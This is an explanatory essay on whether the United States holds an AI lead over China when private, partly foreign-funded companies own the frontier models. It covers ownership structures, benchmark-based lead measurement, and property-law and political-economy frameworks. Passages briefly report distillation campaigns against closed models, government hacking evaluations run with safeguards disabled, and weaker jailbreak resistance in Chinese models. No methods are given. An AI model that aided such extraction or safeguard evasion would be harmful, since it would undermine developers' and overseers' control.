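# Whether a country has an AI lead when competing private companies hold it

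## Frontier AI companies and the claim that a country leads

On May 14, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Washington could hold talks with China on artificial intelligence "because we are in the lead". Speaking from Beijing, where Presidents Trump and Xi were meeting, he added that he doubted the same discussions would take place if China were as far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). In the same interview, he named the leading companies as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the large language models behind the chatbots Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. All three companies are American, but the US government owns none of them, and they compete for many of the same customers.

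A country's lead in AI is how long ago its best model passed the level that a rival country's best model has now reached. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that China's top models trailed the American ones by several months or more (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). A company's lead is the same interval measured against its nearest competitor, which may be in the same city. Whether a politician is right that the United States is ahead therefore depends on the models that companies have trained.

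Bessent used "we" in more than one sense. In the transcript that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, he says "We have the greatest A.I. companies", where "we" can only be the country. A few sentences later he treats the government and the companies as separate parties, calling the companies "very good partners" and everything they have done "voluntary", which implies that they could have declined. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports him saying that "we" would put American best practices and American values into the models and then roll those out to the world. Here "we" seems to mean whoever decides what goes into the models. Two weeks later, at a White House briefing, he again spoke for the country while describing the companies as a separate party, saying "We're an AI superpower"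 and calling the labs "excellent partners", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*.

President Trump has attributed the American lead to permission that the government gave AI companies. Asked by Fox News about guardrails, he said that the United States was leading China "by a lot" because he had given the companies the right to build their own power plants.

This is normal in political speech. A trade minister who talks about "our" car industry does not claim to own the factories, but can still tax the cars or stop them at the border. This looser sense of "we" is enough for a boast, but it may not be enough for a negotiation, because the other side will want to know what the speaker can deliver.

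### Who owns and funds the frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Besides the three companies Bessent named, Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Elon Musk's xAI train large models in the United States. Chan testified that the Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

Anthropic is the best documented of the American companies because it had to publish a prospectus before it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, used that filing to put Amazon's holding at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Neither holding carries a vote. The seven founders hold a single special share through a company of their own. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*,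 that share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and ordinary shareholders have the rest. This gives the founders only part of the control Lichtenberg attributes to them, because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of the board. The trust is designed to have five independent trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. Buying a large block of shares would therefore give an investor little power to steer Anthropic.

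At OpenAI, too, the largest funders are not in charge. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the commercial company. Its equity and share rights in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, and notes that only the foundation appoints the board. OpenAI has since sold a great deal of stock to new investors, which will have diluted both stakes. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), Amazon committed $50 billion in February 2026, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank committed $30 billion each. OpenAI closed a $122 billion round in March. In November it raised the first $11 billion of another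 round at a $1.25 trillion valuation, from participants that included a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates.

OpenAI needs this money because its losses exceed its revenue. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relays CNBC's later and higher figure of $15 billion for the round, reports revenue of about $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion in stock compensation. OpenAI therefore has to keep its investors willing to fund it, whatever country they live in.

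Google develops Gemini inside Alphabet, a listed company whose large advertising and cloud businesses can pay for the work. Nairametrics reports that Humain, which the Saudi sovereign wealth fund set up, invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026 and became a significant minority shareholder. Its stake was to convert into shares of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, after SpaceX and xAI merged.

The competitors also own stakes in one another. Google's Gemini competes with Anthropic's Claude, and Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI and also sells its own Nova models. Microsoft, OpenAI's big early backer, bought shares in the $26 billion private sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing, as did Nvidia and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve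 as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and it must pay whether or not it uses the computers. These companies are rivals, but the one that trains a leading model does not control everything it needs to train the next.

The owners and funders that Lichtenberg, Financial Express and Nairametrics list include Gulf investors but no American government body. If a national lead belonged to whoever paid for it, people in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Tokyo would own part of the American lead.

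The people who run the companies don't describe their work as a state possession either. When OpenAI filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, which it has since postponed, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a post about the future of AI. According to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026), he argued that AI should be distributed broadly and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments. Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, since he was preparing to sell shares to the public, but his position is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI holds its models on Washington's behalf.

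### Private money and public money

The US federal government spends far less on AI than private investors do. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that the government put roughly $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, a ratio of about 33 to 1. The comparison is rough because it leaves out spending by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, covers different years, and includes private money spent on sales staff and office leases as well as research. Even a large correction for these differences would leave private investment far ahead.

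Private spending has also grown greatly since. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion that year. Much of this is for building data centers, some of which the companies will use for things other than AI. Anthropic's listing was to raise $81.3 billion in one day, about 25 times the federal figure. Segal cites OpenAI researchers as saying that private spending on advanced AI may plausibly exceed the military research budgets of nearly every country. The researchers work for one of the companies doing the spending, and they hedged the claim, but it is easy to believe given the figures above.

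Private money also accounts for a good part of the gap with China. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, plans to invest a little over $53 billion across three years, less than a tenth of what the four American companies planned to invest in a single year. Chan attributes Chinese developers' smaller supply of computing power to limited capital and American restrictions on chip sales. The American lead therefore depends partly on investors' willingness to fund a few companies, which could change.

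The Manhattan Project, by contrast, belonged to the government. The US Army ran it from 1942 with public money, and the government owned the laboratory at Los Alamos and the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and kept the fissile material, the bombs and the secrets. Universities and private firms did much of the work as contractors. The chemical company DuPont, for example, built and ran the Hanford reactors for its costs and a fee of one dollar. Roosevelt could therefore agree with Churchill at Quebec in 1943 to pool the work with Britain, and Congress could cut off most of that cooperation with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, without the consent of any shareholders. Segal counts nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet among the fields in which public funding drove the discoveries behind American power. With AI, a government has to ask the companies what they have because, as Segal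 writes, the ability to build new models and the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses are mainly inside the companies.

### What a company keeps, rents out and publishes

What would a state hold if it held the AI lead? A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. To make one, a developer runs a training program on many thousands of specialized chips. The program adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's output fits the training material. The weights are expensive to produce, but they are stored as a computer file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model on suitable chips without paying for the training.

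For that reason most of the top American developers offer hosted access instead of handing the weights to customers. The customer sends a request over the internet, the model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company operates, and only the answer comes back. Chan describes the two usual forms, a paid subscription and an API, which is a connection that lets other software send the requests. With hosted access the developer can watch what people ask, refuse a customer, or switch the service off. It may share that control with other companies. According to Lichtenberg's account of the prospectus, sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a good many of Claude's users reach it through another company's platform.

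An open-weight model, often called "open source", is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, and Chan reports that their models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. American developers have less commercial reason to publish weights, though Google, OpenAI and Nvidia have each released some open-weight models. A developer that regrets publishing a model can stop issuing new versions, but it can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

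Hosted access lets customers use a model without receiving its weights, but other developers can still copy part of the model's ability through distillation. A developer sends a large number of requests to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own weaker model to produce similar ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all described large campaigns of this kind against their models, and Anthropic attributes those against Claude to several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek. Chan thinks the campaigns are serious but explain only part of China's progress, because distillation can improve a model only so much and the Chinese developers also do original research.

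Treasury Secretary Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling from closed American models and that the United States needed more open models to compete (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). To get American companies to publish their weights, he would have to persuade them. Chan, who wants much the same thing, suggests that the government might offer them money.

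### Why it matters who has the lead

People have long disagreed about what a leading state should do with its lead. Some want the state to share it by pooling safety research or by offering a rival access to the technology in return for restraint. Others want the state to keep as long a lead as it can. Trump leaned toward the second view in September 2026, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both sides tend to assume that the state has the lead. If companies have it instead, a few boards of directors and their security staff would have to act on any advice to keep it. The government could fulfill a promise to share it only as far as it controls those companies, which have so far, in Bessent's word, been cooperating voluntarily.

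A state's hold over a company is better judged by what the state can make happen than by ownership, because governments control many things they do not own. A state may have power over some acts but not others. For example, it may be able to block an export without being able to order a company to make the product. The following chapters therefore test three powers separately. The power to withhold is a state's ability to stop a company from giving its technology to others. The power to direct is its ability to decide how the company uses or develops that technology. The power to transfer is its ability to give the technology, or access to it, to someone else.

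## Measuring a country's lead and a company's lead

The value of any of these powers to a state depends on how far ahead its companies are and how much of that lead comes from a single company. Both can be measured by using one scale to score the best model that each of the country's companies has released by a given date. The highest score is the national frontier, and the national lead is the time since that frontier passed the rival's present level. A company's lead is the time since its own best score passed that level.

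Let F(t) be the highest score that any of the country's companies has reached by date t, and let R(t) be the rival country's highest score by the same date. The national lead on date t is t − s, where s is the earliest date on which F(s) was above R(t).

Suppose company X reaches some level of capability in month 0, company Y in month 1.5, company Z in month 2 and a foreign rival in month 7. The country's lead is 7 months. X leads Y by 1.5 months, and that is also all X adds to the country's lead, because without X, Y would be first and the country would still lead by 5.5 months. Y and Z add nothing by this count, since the lead stays at 7 months if either drops out. If any one company stopped work, the country would keep at least 5.5 months of its lead, because the others would still be ahead of the rival.

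A company can shorten or erase the country's lead by giving its model to the rival. If X hands over the weights in month 0, the rival has the capability immediately and the 7-month lead disappears. Even Z, the slowest of the three, could cut the lead to 2 months by giving its model away on the day it finished. X's restraint shortens the lead by 1.5 months, compared with 7 if X gives its model away. A state trying to withhold a capability therefore has to bind every company that has it, while a state trying to transfer the capability needs only one of them.

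The 1.5-month figure is correct only if Y and Z would keep to their dates whatever X did. They might slow down if X stopped, because they would have less to catch up with, and the country would then lose more than 1.5 months of its lead.

### How often the top place changes

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes data that can be used to apply these definitions to real companies. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks) into one number for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to a little under four weeks of progress.

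OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. No model has lasted nearly as long since. From then through June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 leading models, which held the top place for a median of about seven weeks. About half the time, one OpenAI model replaced another, though The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described the lead as changing hands 17 times. In Epoch's data of September 1, 2026, the top place passed from one company to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI took it back with GPT-6 Astra in September. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was on top, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch's scores, bringing the total to at least eleven changes of company.

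OpenAI held first place for about 80% of the time between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, which took the lead on June 9, 2026. Google led twice, for 16 and 23 days.

The count of changes is uncertain, because Epoch treats any increase in the score as a change at the top, however small. In its July edition, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.29 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. By September Epoch had refitted the index with new data, and Fable 5 was 0.77 points ahead. The margin of error on each score is several points, so nobody can say with confidence which company led in June 2026, though it is much safer to say that the leader was American.

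### The gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI also measured the national lead by taking the best Chinese model's score each day and calculating how long ago the best American model last scored at or below it, treating scores within one point as equal. By this measure, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months and was longest just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024.

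Epoch's newer scores allow the same calculation for 2026. The table covers four models, each the best from China when it came out. For each one, it shows when American companies passed that model's level, how long the national lead was on the day of the Chinese release, and how long that lead would have been without the company that passed the level first.

| Chinese model, release date and score | First American companies to pass that score | National lead | Lead without the first company |
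|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, January 27, 2026 (148.2) | OpenAI, August 7, 2025; Google, November 18; Anthropic, November 24 | 5.7 months | 2.3 months |
| Kimi K2.6, April 20, 2026 (151.0) | Google, November 18, 2025; OpenAI, December 11; Anthropic, February 5, 2026 | 5.0 months | 4.3 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max, May 19, 2026 (153.6) | OpenAI, December 11, 2025; Anthropic, February 5, 2026; Google, February 19 | 5.2 months | 3.4 months |
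| Kimi K3, July 16, 2026 (157.3) | OpenAI, March 5, 2026; Anthropic, May 28 | 4.4 months | 1.6 months |

Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, fits the invented example well. Google was the first to pass Kimi K2.6's level, and OpenAI followed 23 days later, so without Google the United States' lead would have been only 23 days shorter. By the time Moonshot released the model, Meta and xAI had passed that level too.

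Moonshot's next big model, Kimi K3, doesn't fit nearly as well. OpenAI alone accounts for 2.8 of the 4.4 months, so the United States would have lost most of its lead if that one company had held back. Google, Meta and xAI had still not matched K3's score when Epoch drew its data on September 1, so if OpenAI and Anthropic had both held back, a Chinese company would have been in front. The margins of error for K3 and the American models just above it overlap, so the remaining 1.6 months could really be zero. Still, by these scores, five American companies were ahead of every Chinese company in April 2026, and only two were in July.

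Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough check on these figures. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used the same index and found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found in October 2025. The size of the gap doesn't show how much of this closeness comes from distillation.

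### Why months and scores can disagree

Companies release models every few weeks or months, so capability rises in steps. Between Chinese releases, the American lead grows by one day every day, even if American companies release nothing. On July 15, 2026, the best Chinese model was still Qwen3.7-Max and the lead was 7.1 months. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the lead fell to 4.4 months.

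A gap in points behaves differently because it changes whenever either side releases a better model. When Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, it was 7.6 points behind the best American model. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to 10.7 points, but the lead in months grew by only those three days. The lead in months is counted from the first American model that passed the rival's level, so later American releases don't affect it, while the gap in points is measured to the best American model. Edwards and Emberson's averages for open-weight models show the same difference. They report a gap of 8 points alongside the four months, but at 14 points a year, 8 points should take almost seven months to cover.

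In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that a rival's score will seldom exactly match one of the leader's past scores, so an analyst has to choose what to compare it with. For Kimi K3, the American lead is 4.4 months counting from the American record just above its score, 5.3 months counting from the record just below, and about 5.1 months counting from the point where a smooth line through the American records crosses K3's level. scaling01 prefers fitted lines, which remove some of the chance effects of release dates but also show progress on days when no new model existed. Whichever method an analyst uses, the lead can't be stated more exactly than "about four or five months."

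The same gap can seem negligible when expressed as a percentage. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's annual AI Index described the performance gap as "effectively closed" in its 2026 edition, with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. According to the index, American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025. Epoch's data show no change in the lead, and its table puts R1 about three points behind OpenAI's o1.

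The two sources must be measuring different things. The 2025 edition of the Stanford index took its comparison from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The best models have ratings of around 1,500 there, so if the 2.7% comes from ratings based on such votes, it is a difference of about 40 points, and voters would choose the American model about 56 times in 100. That margin is narrow, but many people ask questions that both models can answer well, so their votes provide little evidence about tasks that only one model can do.

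Percentages are also misleading on any scale whose zero is arbitrary. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5, or 3.2% of Fable 5's score. If Epoch had set its scale 100 points lower, the gap would be 8%, but the lag would still be 4.4 months.

### Kimi K3 on hacking tasks

Tests of a single skill can show a much larger gap. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test AI models. A week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, they published a joint assessment of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarizes the results.

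ExploitBench tests how well models can turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. But Kimi K3 never made the target computer run any code the attacker likes, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

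The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven of ten.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them. K3's overall cyber score also has a wide margin of error because it depends on the 41 tasks of one benchmark. Even so, the difference between no successes and 20 is large. A negotiator might conclude from the Stanford figure alone that the United States had nothing left to trade, but from the ExploitBench result alone that it had a great deal.

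A country whose models are months behind in capability can be further behind in controlling them. CAISI has also compared how well models resist misuse. Chan told Congress that investigations by CAISI and others had found Chinese models weaker than American ones at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

### What the highest score leaves out

Measuring a country's frontier by its highest-scoring model assumes that one model is best at everything. Suppose company X's model scores 90 in coding and 70 in biology, and company Y's scores 75 and 85. Both average 80, so the national frontier on a combined index is 80. A government that could use both models would have 90 in coding and 85 in biology, an average of 87.5. When companies are strong in different fields, a combined index understates the country's capability, provided that someone can use all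 the companies' models.

The index measures only language models, so it leaves out fields such as self-driving and robotics. Chan says that Google's Waymo and Tesla are widely regarded as the world leaders in self-driving, and that Physical Intelligence, an American startup, has some of the best models for controlling robots. But he thinks American robotics firms may struggle to match Chinese manufacturers in producing the robots themselves. A country's companies can therefore lead in one part of a technology while a rival country's companies lead in another, and a single number of months would not describe both.

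The index also leaves out models that companies haven't released. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own. Partner organizations were already using the model to find and fix bugs before the public could use it. Epoch's July data list an early version without a score. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the model may already have had a large effect, and reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing makes it likely, but not certain, that the model found them.

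Chinese companies may also have better models than the ones they have released. But if American companies hold their strongest models back for longer, the true American lead is larger than the lead measured from released models. Only the companies would know how much larger, which would make it hard for a government to use the difference in negotiations.

### Whether the frontier is the right thing to measure

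All of these numbers matter much less if Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is right. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries overtake one another by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, more than by inventing it first or dominating the industry that makes it. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, is useful in almost every industry, but only after firms have reorganized their work around it and found enough people who know how to use it, which usually takes decades.

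Ding supports this with two historical examples. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time. Ding argues that the United States still pulled ahead economically because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, who carried machine production from one industry to the next. A century later, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because computing spread more widely across its businesses, which had more software engineers to draw on.

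If AI follows this pattern, a five-month lead in models will matter little compared with twenty or thirty years of adoption. Chinese policy seems to rest on a similar view. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI across many sectors and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most things people can. The government's "AI Plus" program promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, education and public services. Foreign firms also use Chinese open-weight models. The American company Airbnb, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent.

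This does not mean that China is ahead by Ding's measure. He has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technologies than its research record would suggest, and Chan credits American startups and businesses with driving adoption in the United States. Unlike a lead in models, a lead in adoption would consist of the habits and skills of millions of workers in thousands of firms, so no company or government could leak it or hand it over.

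The main reply to Ding is that frontier AI, unlike electricity, may matter before it spreads widely, because a small team with access to the best model can use some capabilities at once. Cyberattack is the clearest case. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model of eighteen months earlier. When capabilities improve that quickly, a lead of a few months can let one country do something another can't. Some people also expect AI to speed up AI research itself, in which case a small lead might grow before the rest of the economy adopted the technology. This is more speculative, and Ding's historical cases can't settle it, because neither chemicals nor memory chips improved themselves.

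Adoption still matters for cyber defense. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that frontier models may be finding flaws faster than organizations can fix them, and AI-run attacks so far have mostly exploited old weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A country with the best model could know about thousands of flaws in its own networks and still be too slow to fix them. A lead of a few months is therefore worth most in tasks that a small group can carry out alone, such as attacking a network, and much less in tasks that need the cooperation of a whole economy.

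## What it would mean for a state to hold a lead

A government that wanted to exploit a lead of a few months in hacking, whether to break into a network or to patch its own, would first need a company to let it use the model, even if the leading companies were on its territory. Property lawyers treat ownership as a bundle of separate rights and duties that different people can have, which is a good way to work out what else the government would need.

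### Ownership in eleven parts

The best-known list of these rights and duties comes from "Ownership", a 1961 essay by the Oxford lawyer Tony Honoré. The *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)* (2012) describes him as internationally known for his work on the subject. Honoré listed eleven, which he called the incidents of ownership. Someone who owns a car outright has all of them. If she leases it to a neighbor for a year, the neighbor gets possession and use, but she is still the owner. Honoré concluded that no single incident is essential to ownership.

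The table applies his list to a frontier model. The last column shows what a state has through jurisdiction alone, meaning its ordinary legal authority over people, companies and property on its territory, before it signs a contract, buys shares or passes a law aimed at AI companies.

| Incident | What it means for a frontier model | What the state has by jurisdiction alone |
|---|---|---|
| Right to possess | Keeping exclusive control of the weights | Nothing, apart from temporary seizure under a court order |
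| Right to use | Running the model for one's own purposes | Only what any customer can buy |
| Right to manage | Deciding who else may use the model, and how | Can forbid some uses |
| Right to the income | Collecting subscriptions and fees | A share, through taxes |
| Right to the capital | Selling, giving away, changing or deleting the weights | Can forbid a sale or gift |
| Right to security | Keeping the model when others want to take it | Can take property under some laws, usually by paying for it |
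| Transmissibility | Passing the model to a successor, such as a company that buys the developer | Can block some buyers |
| Absence of term | Having rights that never expire | Nothing |
| Duty to prevent harm | Not using the model to injure other people | Sets the duty and punishes breaches |
| Liability to execution | Losing the model to creditors over unpaid debts | Its courts enforce the debts, including unpaid tax |
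| Residuary character | Getting full control back when a license ends | Nothing |

The state can mostly just forbid things and take a share of the money. It needs further authority, such as a contract or a new statute, to run the model on its own terms, choose what the company builds next or give the weights to an ally. A legislature could supply most of these missing powers if it had the votes and the constitution allowed it. Until it does, a foreign government would be sensible to discount them.

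The rest of the analysis relies on three powers, which come from two rows of this table. The power to withhold lets the state veto the company's exercise of its right to the capital, by stopping it from selling the weights or giving them away. It also covers hosted access, which the company grants under its right to manage. Jurisdiction gives the state much of this power, since a company with its offices and bank accounts inside the country has strong reasons to obey a prohibition.

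The power to direct a company is the right to manage it. Jurisdiction gives a state only part of that power, the ability to forbid. A state can make it a crime to use a model for fraud even if it cannot make the developer train a model for the navy.

The right to the capital includes the power to transfer, which lets an owner hand the thing to somebody else. A state that wants to transfer the weights must also get possession of them. If it promises an ally hosted access instead, it needs control over management so that it can make the company keep the servers running and the ally's account open.

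Honoré's list fits a model better than a lead, because a model is a file that someone can keep secure, while a lead is a comparison between that file and the models others have trained. OpenAI can sue someone who steals its weights, but it has no claim against a competitor that trains an equally good model by its own research. Nobody owns a lead in that sense, including the company that is ahead. Companies and states can, however, control some of the things a lead depends on, such as weights, chips and research secrets.

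### The argument that no national lead exists

Segal writes that the question of who should govern AI, the firms or the state, remains unanswered. A skeptic could go further and argue that the United States has no lead at all:

1. A country has an AI lead only if its state has one.
2. To have an asset is to be able to decide how it is used.
3. The companies, and not the state, decide how frontier models are used.
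4. So the state has no AI lead, and neither does the country.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but the premise that a country has only what its state has is the easiest to reject. Governments have long counted privately owned merchant ships as a national strength. In 1982 Britain requisitioned P&O's liner *Canberra* to carry troops to the Falkland Islands. The ship was already part of Britain's strength at sea, because it could carry people and earn money, and because the government could requisition it in an emergency.

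A skilled workforce is an even clearer case, since no government can own its engineers. Segal treats researchers as part of the balance of power between countries, reporting that the United States attracts the world's most talented AI researchers and that China trains close to half of the top tier. A researcher who studied in Beijing and works in San Francisco adds to American strength today and is also some evidence of the strength of Chinese universities, though neither government can decide what she works on.

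The skeptic could answer, correctly, that the *Canberra* became useful for fighting a war only when the government took control of it. This suggests that "lead" can mean two different things. It can mean that people in a country are capable in AI, as they might be in shipping, or that the government can deliberately use that capability.

The premise that having an asset means being able to decide its use is too strict a test of ownership. A landlord owns a flat even though the tenant decides who sleeps there, and people own shares through pension funds whose managers cast the votes. The premise is much more reasonable as a test of what someone can bargain with. The landlord can't promise the flat to a new tenant for next week if the current lease has a year to run. The skeptic would therefore do better to drop the claim about ownership and say that a state can bargain only with assets whose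 use it can decide.

The companies make most of the decisions, including what to train, when to release it and what to charge. But a government can rule out some choices and penalize others. The Pentagon, for example, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, in what Segal describes as an apparent bid to punish the company. The ability to punish a company for its decisions gives a government some power over them, but less than it would have if it made the decisions itself.

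With these corrections, the argument shows that Washington can use some decisions about American models in bargaining but not others, so a foreign negotiator would have to ask about each decision separately. The argument no longer shows that the American lead is imaginary.

### Reich and Tyson on whose strength a company is

In the early 1990s, when the rival they worried about was Japan, Americans argued over whether a company's strength belongs to its country. Robert Reich, later President Clinton's labor secretary, began the dispute with "Who Is Us?", a 1990 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. The article compares two companies. Corporation A has American owners and headquarters, but does most of its research and complex manufacturing abroad. Corporation B has foreign owners and headquarters, but does much of this work in the United States. Reich thought B mattered more to America's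 economic future, because it gave Americans skills and well-paid work.

Laura Tyson (1991), in *They Are Not Us*, accepted the question but argued that few companies were like A or B. In 1988, American multinationals had 78% of their assets and 74% of their employees in the United States, and both shares had risen since 1977. American companies as a whole did only 8.6% of their research and development abroad. Tyson, who later chaired Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, concluded that the success of the American economy was still closely tied to the success of American companies.

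Robert Reich (1991), in *Who Do We Think They Are?*, replied that her figures were circular, because a company counts as an American multinational only if most of its business is in the United States. He also thought the increase since 1977 was misleading, because many entirely domestic companies had cautiously expanded abroad for the first time and joined the group with nearly all their staff still at home.

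For example, suppose the group begins with one company that has 60% of its staff at home, and over ten years that share falls to 55%. Meanwhile a second company of the same size, which had all its staff at home, opens a foreign office and joins the group with 95% at home. The group's average rises from 60% to 75%, even though both companies have moved work abroad.

Fourteen years later, both thought events had supported them. Tyson (2005) reported that American multinationals still did 77% of their production and had 74% of their employees at home in 2001. Reich (2005) said his prediction had been understated, if anything, and pointed out that 48% of American imports came from American companies' operations abroad. Both sets of figures can be correct, since a company can import a lot from its own foreign factories and still do most of its work at home. Tyson seems to have been right that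 companies as a group would not leave quickly, although the set of companies in her later figures also changes, a problem Reich had found in the earlier ones.

Under Reich's test, a country's strength in AI would depend on where the researchers and data centers are, so the Gulf money in OpenAI and xAI would not matter. A Chinese-owned laboratory in California that trained American engineers would count toward American strength, and Google DeepMind's work in London would count toward Britain's. Under Tyson's test, the nationality of the parent company would matter too, because companies tend to keep their best work near headquarters.

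But Reich and Tyson argued mainly about wages, skills and living standards, which are closest to Honoré's right to the income. Tyson treated military technology separately, writing that a foreign company in that field might not be interchangeable with an American one even if their American operations looked exactly alike. She supported the Exon-Florio amendment, which lets the president block foreign takeovers that threaten national security. She also thought control of production sometimes mattered more than ownership. If foreign producers had too much control over something vital to defense, the government could require them to license the capability to domestic producers, or to do their research in the United States with American staff.

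Reich agreed with much of this but asked why American companies should face less strict requirements. His question is more useful to a government that wants to use its AI companies' lead, because a rule against foreign takeovers keeps a company under American ownership but doesn't make its owners cooperate with the government.

Tyson's concern about relying on a few suppliers also applies to domestic companies. In July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had models ahead of China's best, so a government that wanted an American model with that lead had two sellers to choose from.

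### Whether technology companies are sovereign

Reich and Tyson both assumed that governments make the rules and companies work within them. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* (2021), Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued instead that a handful of very large technology companies could now take control over societies, economies and even national security away from states. He called this a "technopolar moment". By his account, states had been the main powers in world affairs for almost 400 years, each sovereign in its own territory. Now, he argued, companies had "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, because they decided what people could see and do there.

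Bremmer put the claim more bluntly in a 2023 Marketplace radio interview, *Forget the U.S. and China — Big Tech is the next world power*. He said governments "are not the decision-makers" in cybersecurity, disinformation and the digital economy. Segal applies the idea to AI. He thinks the companies could set technical and safety standards before governments do, and could cut weaker states off from models in a dispute over tax or content rules. Cutting off a state in this way would be something like an embargo, which is normally imposed by states.

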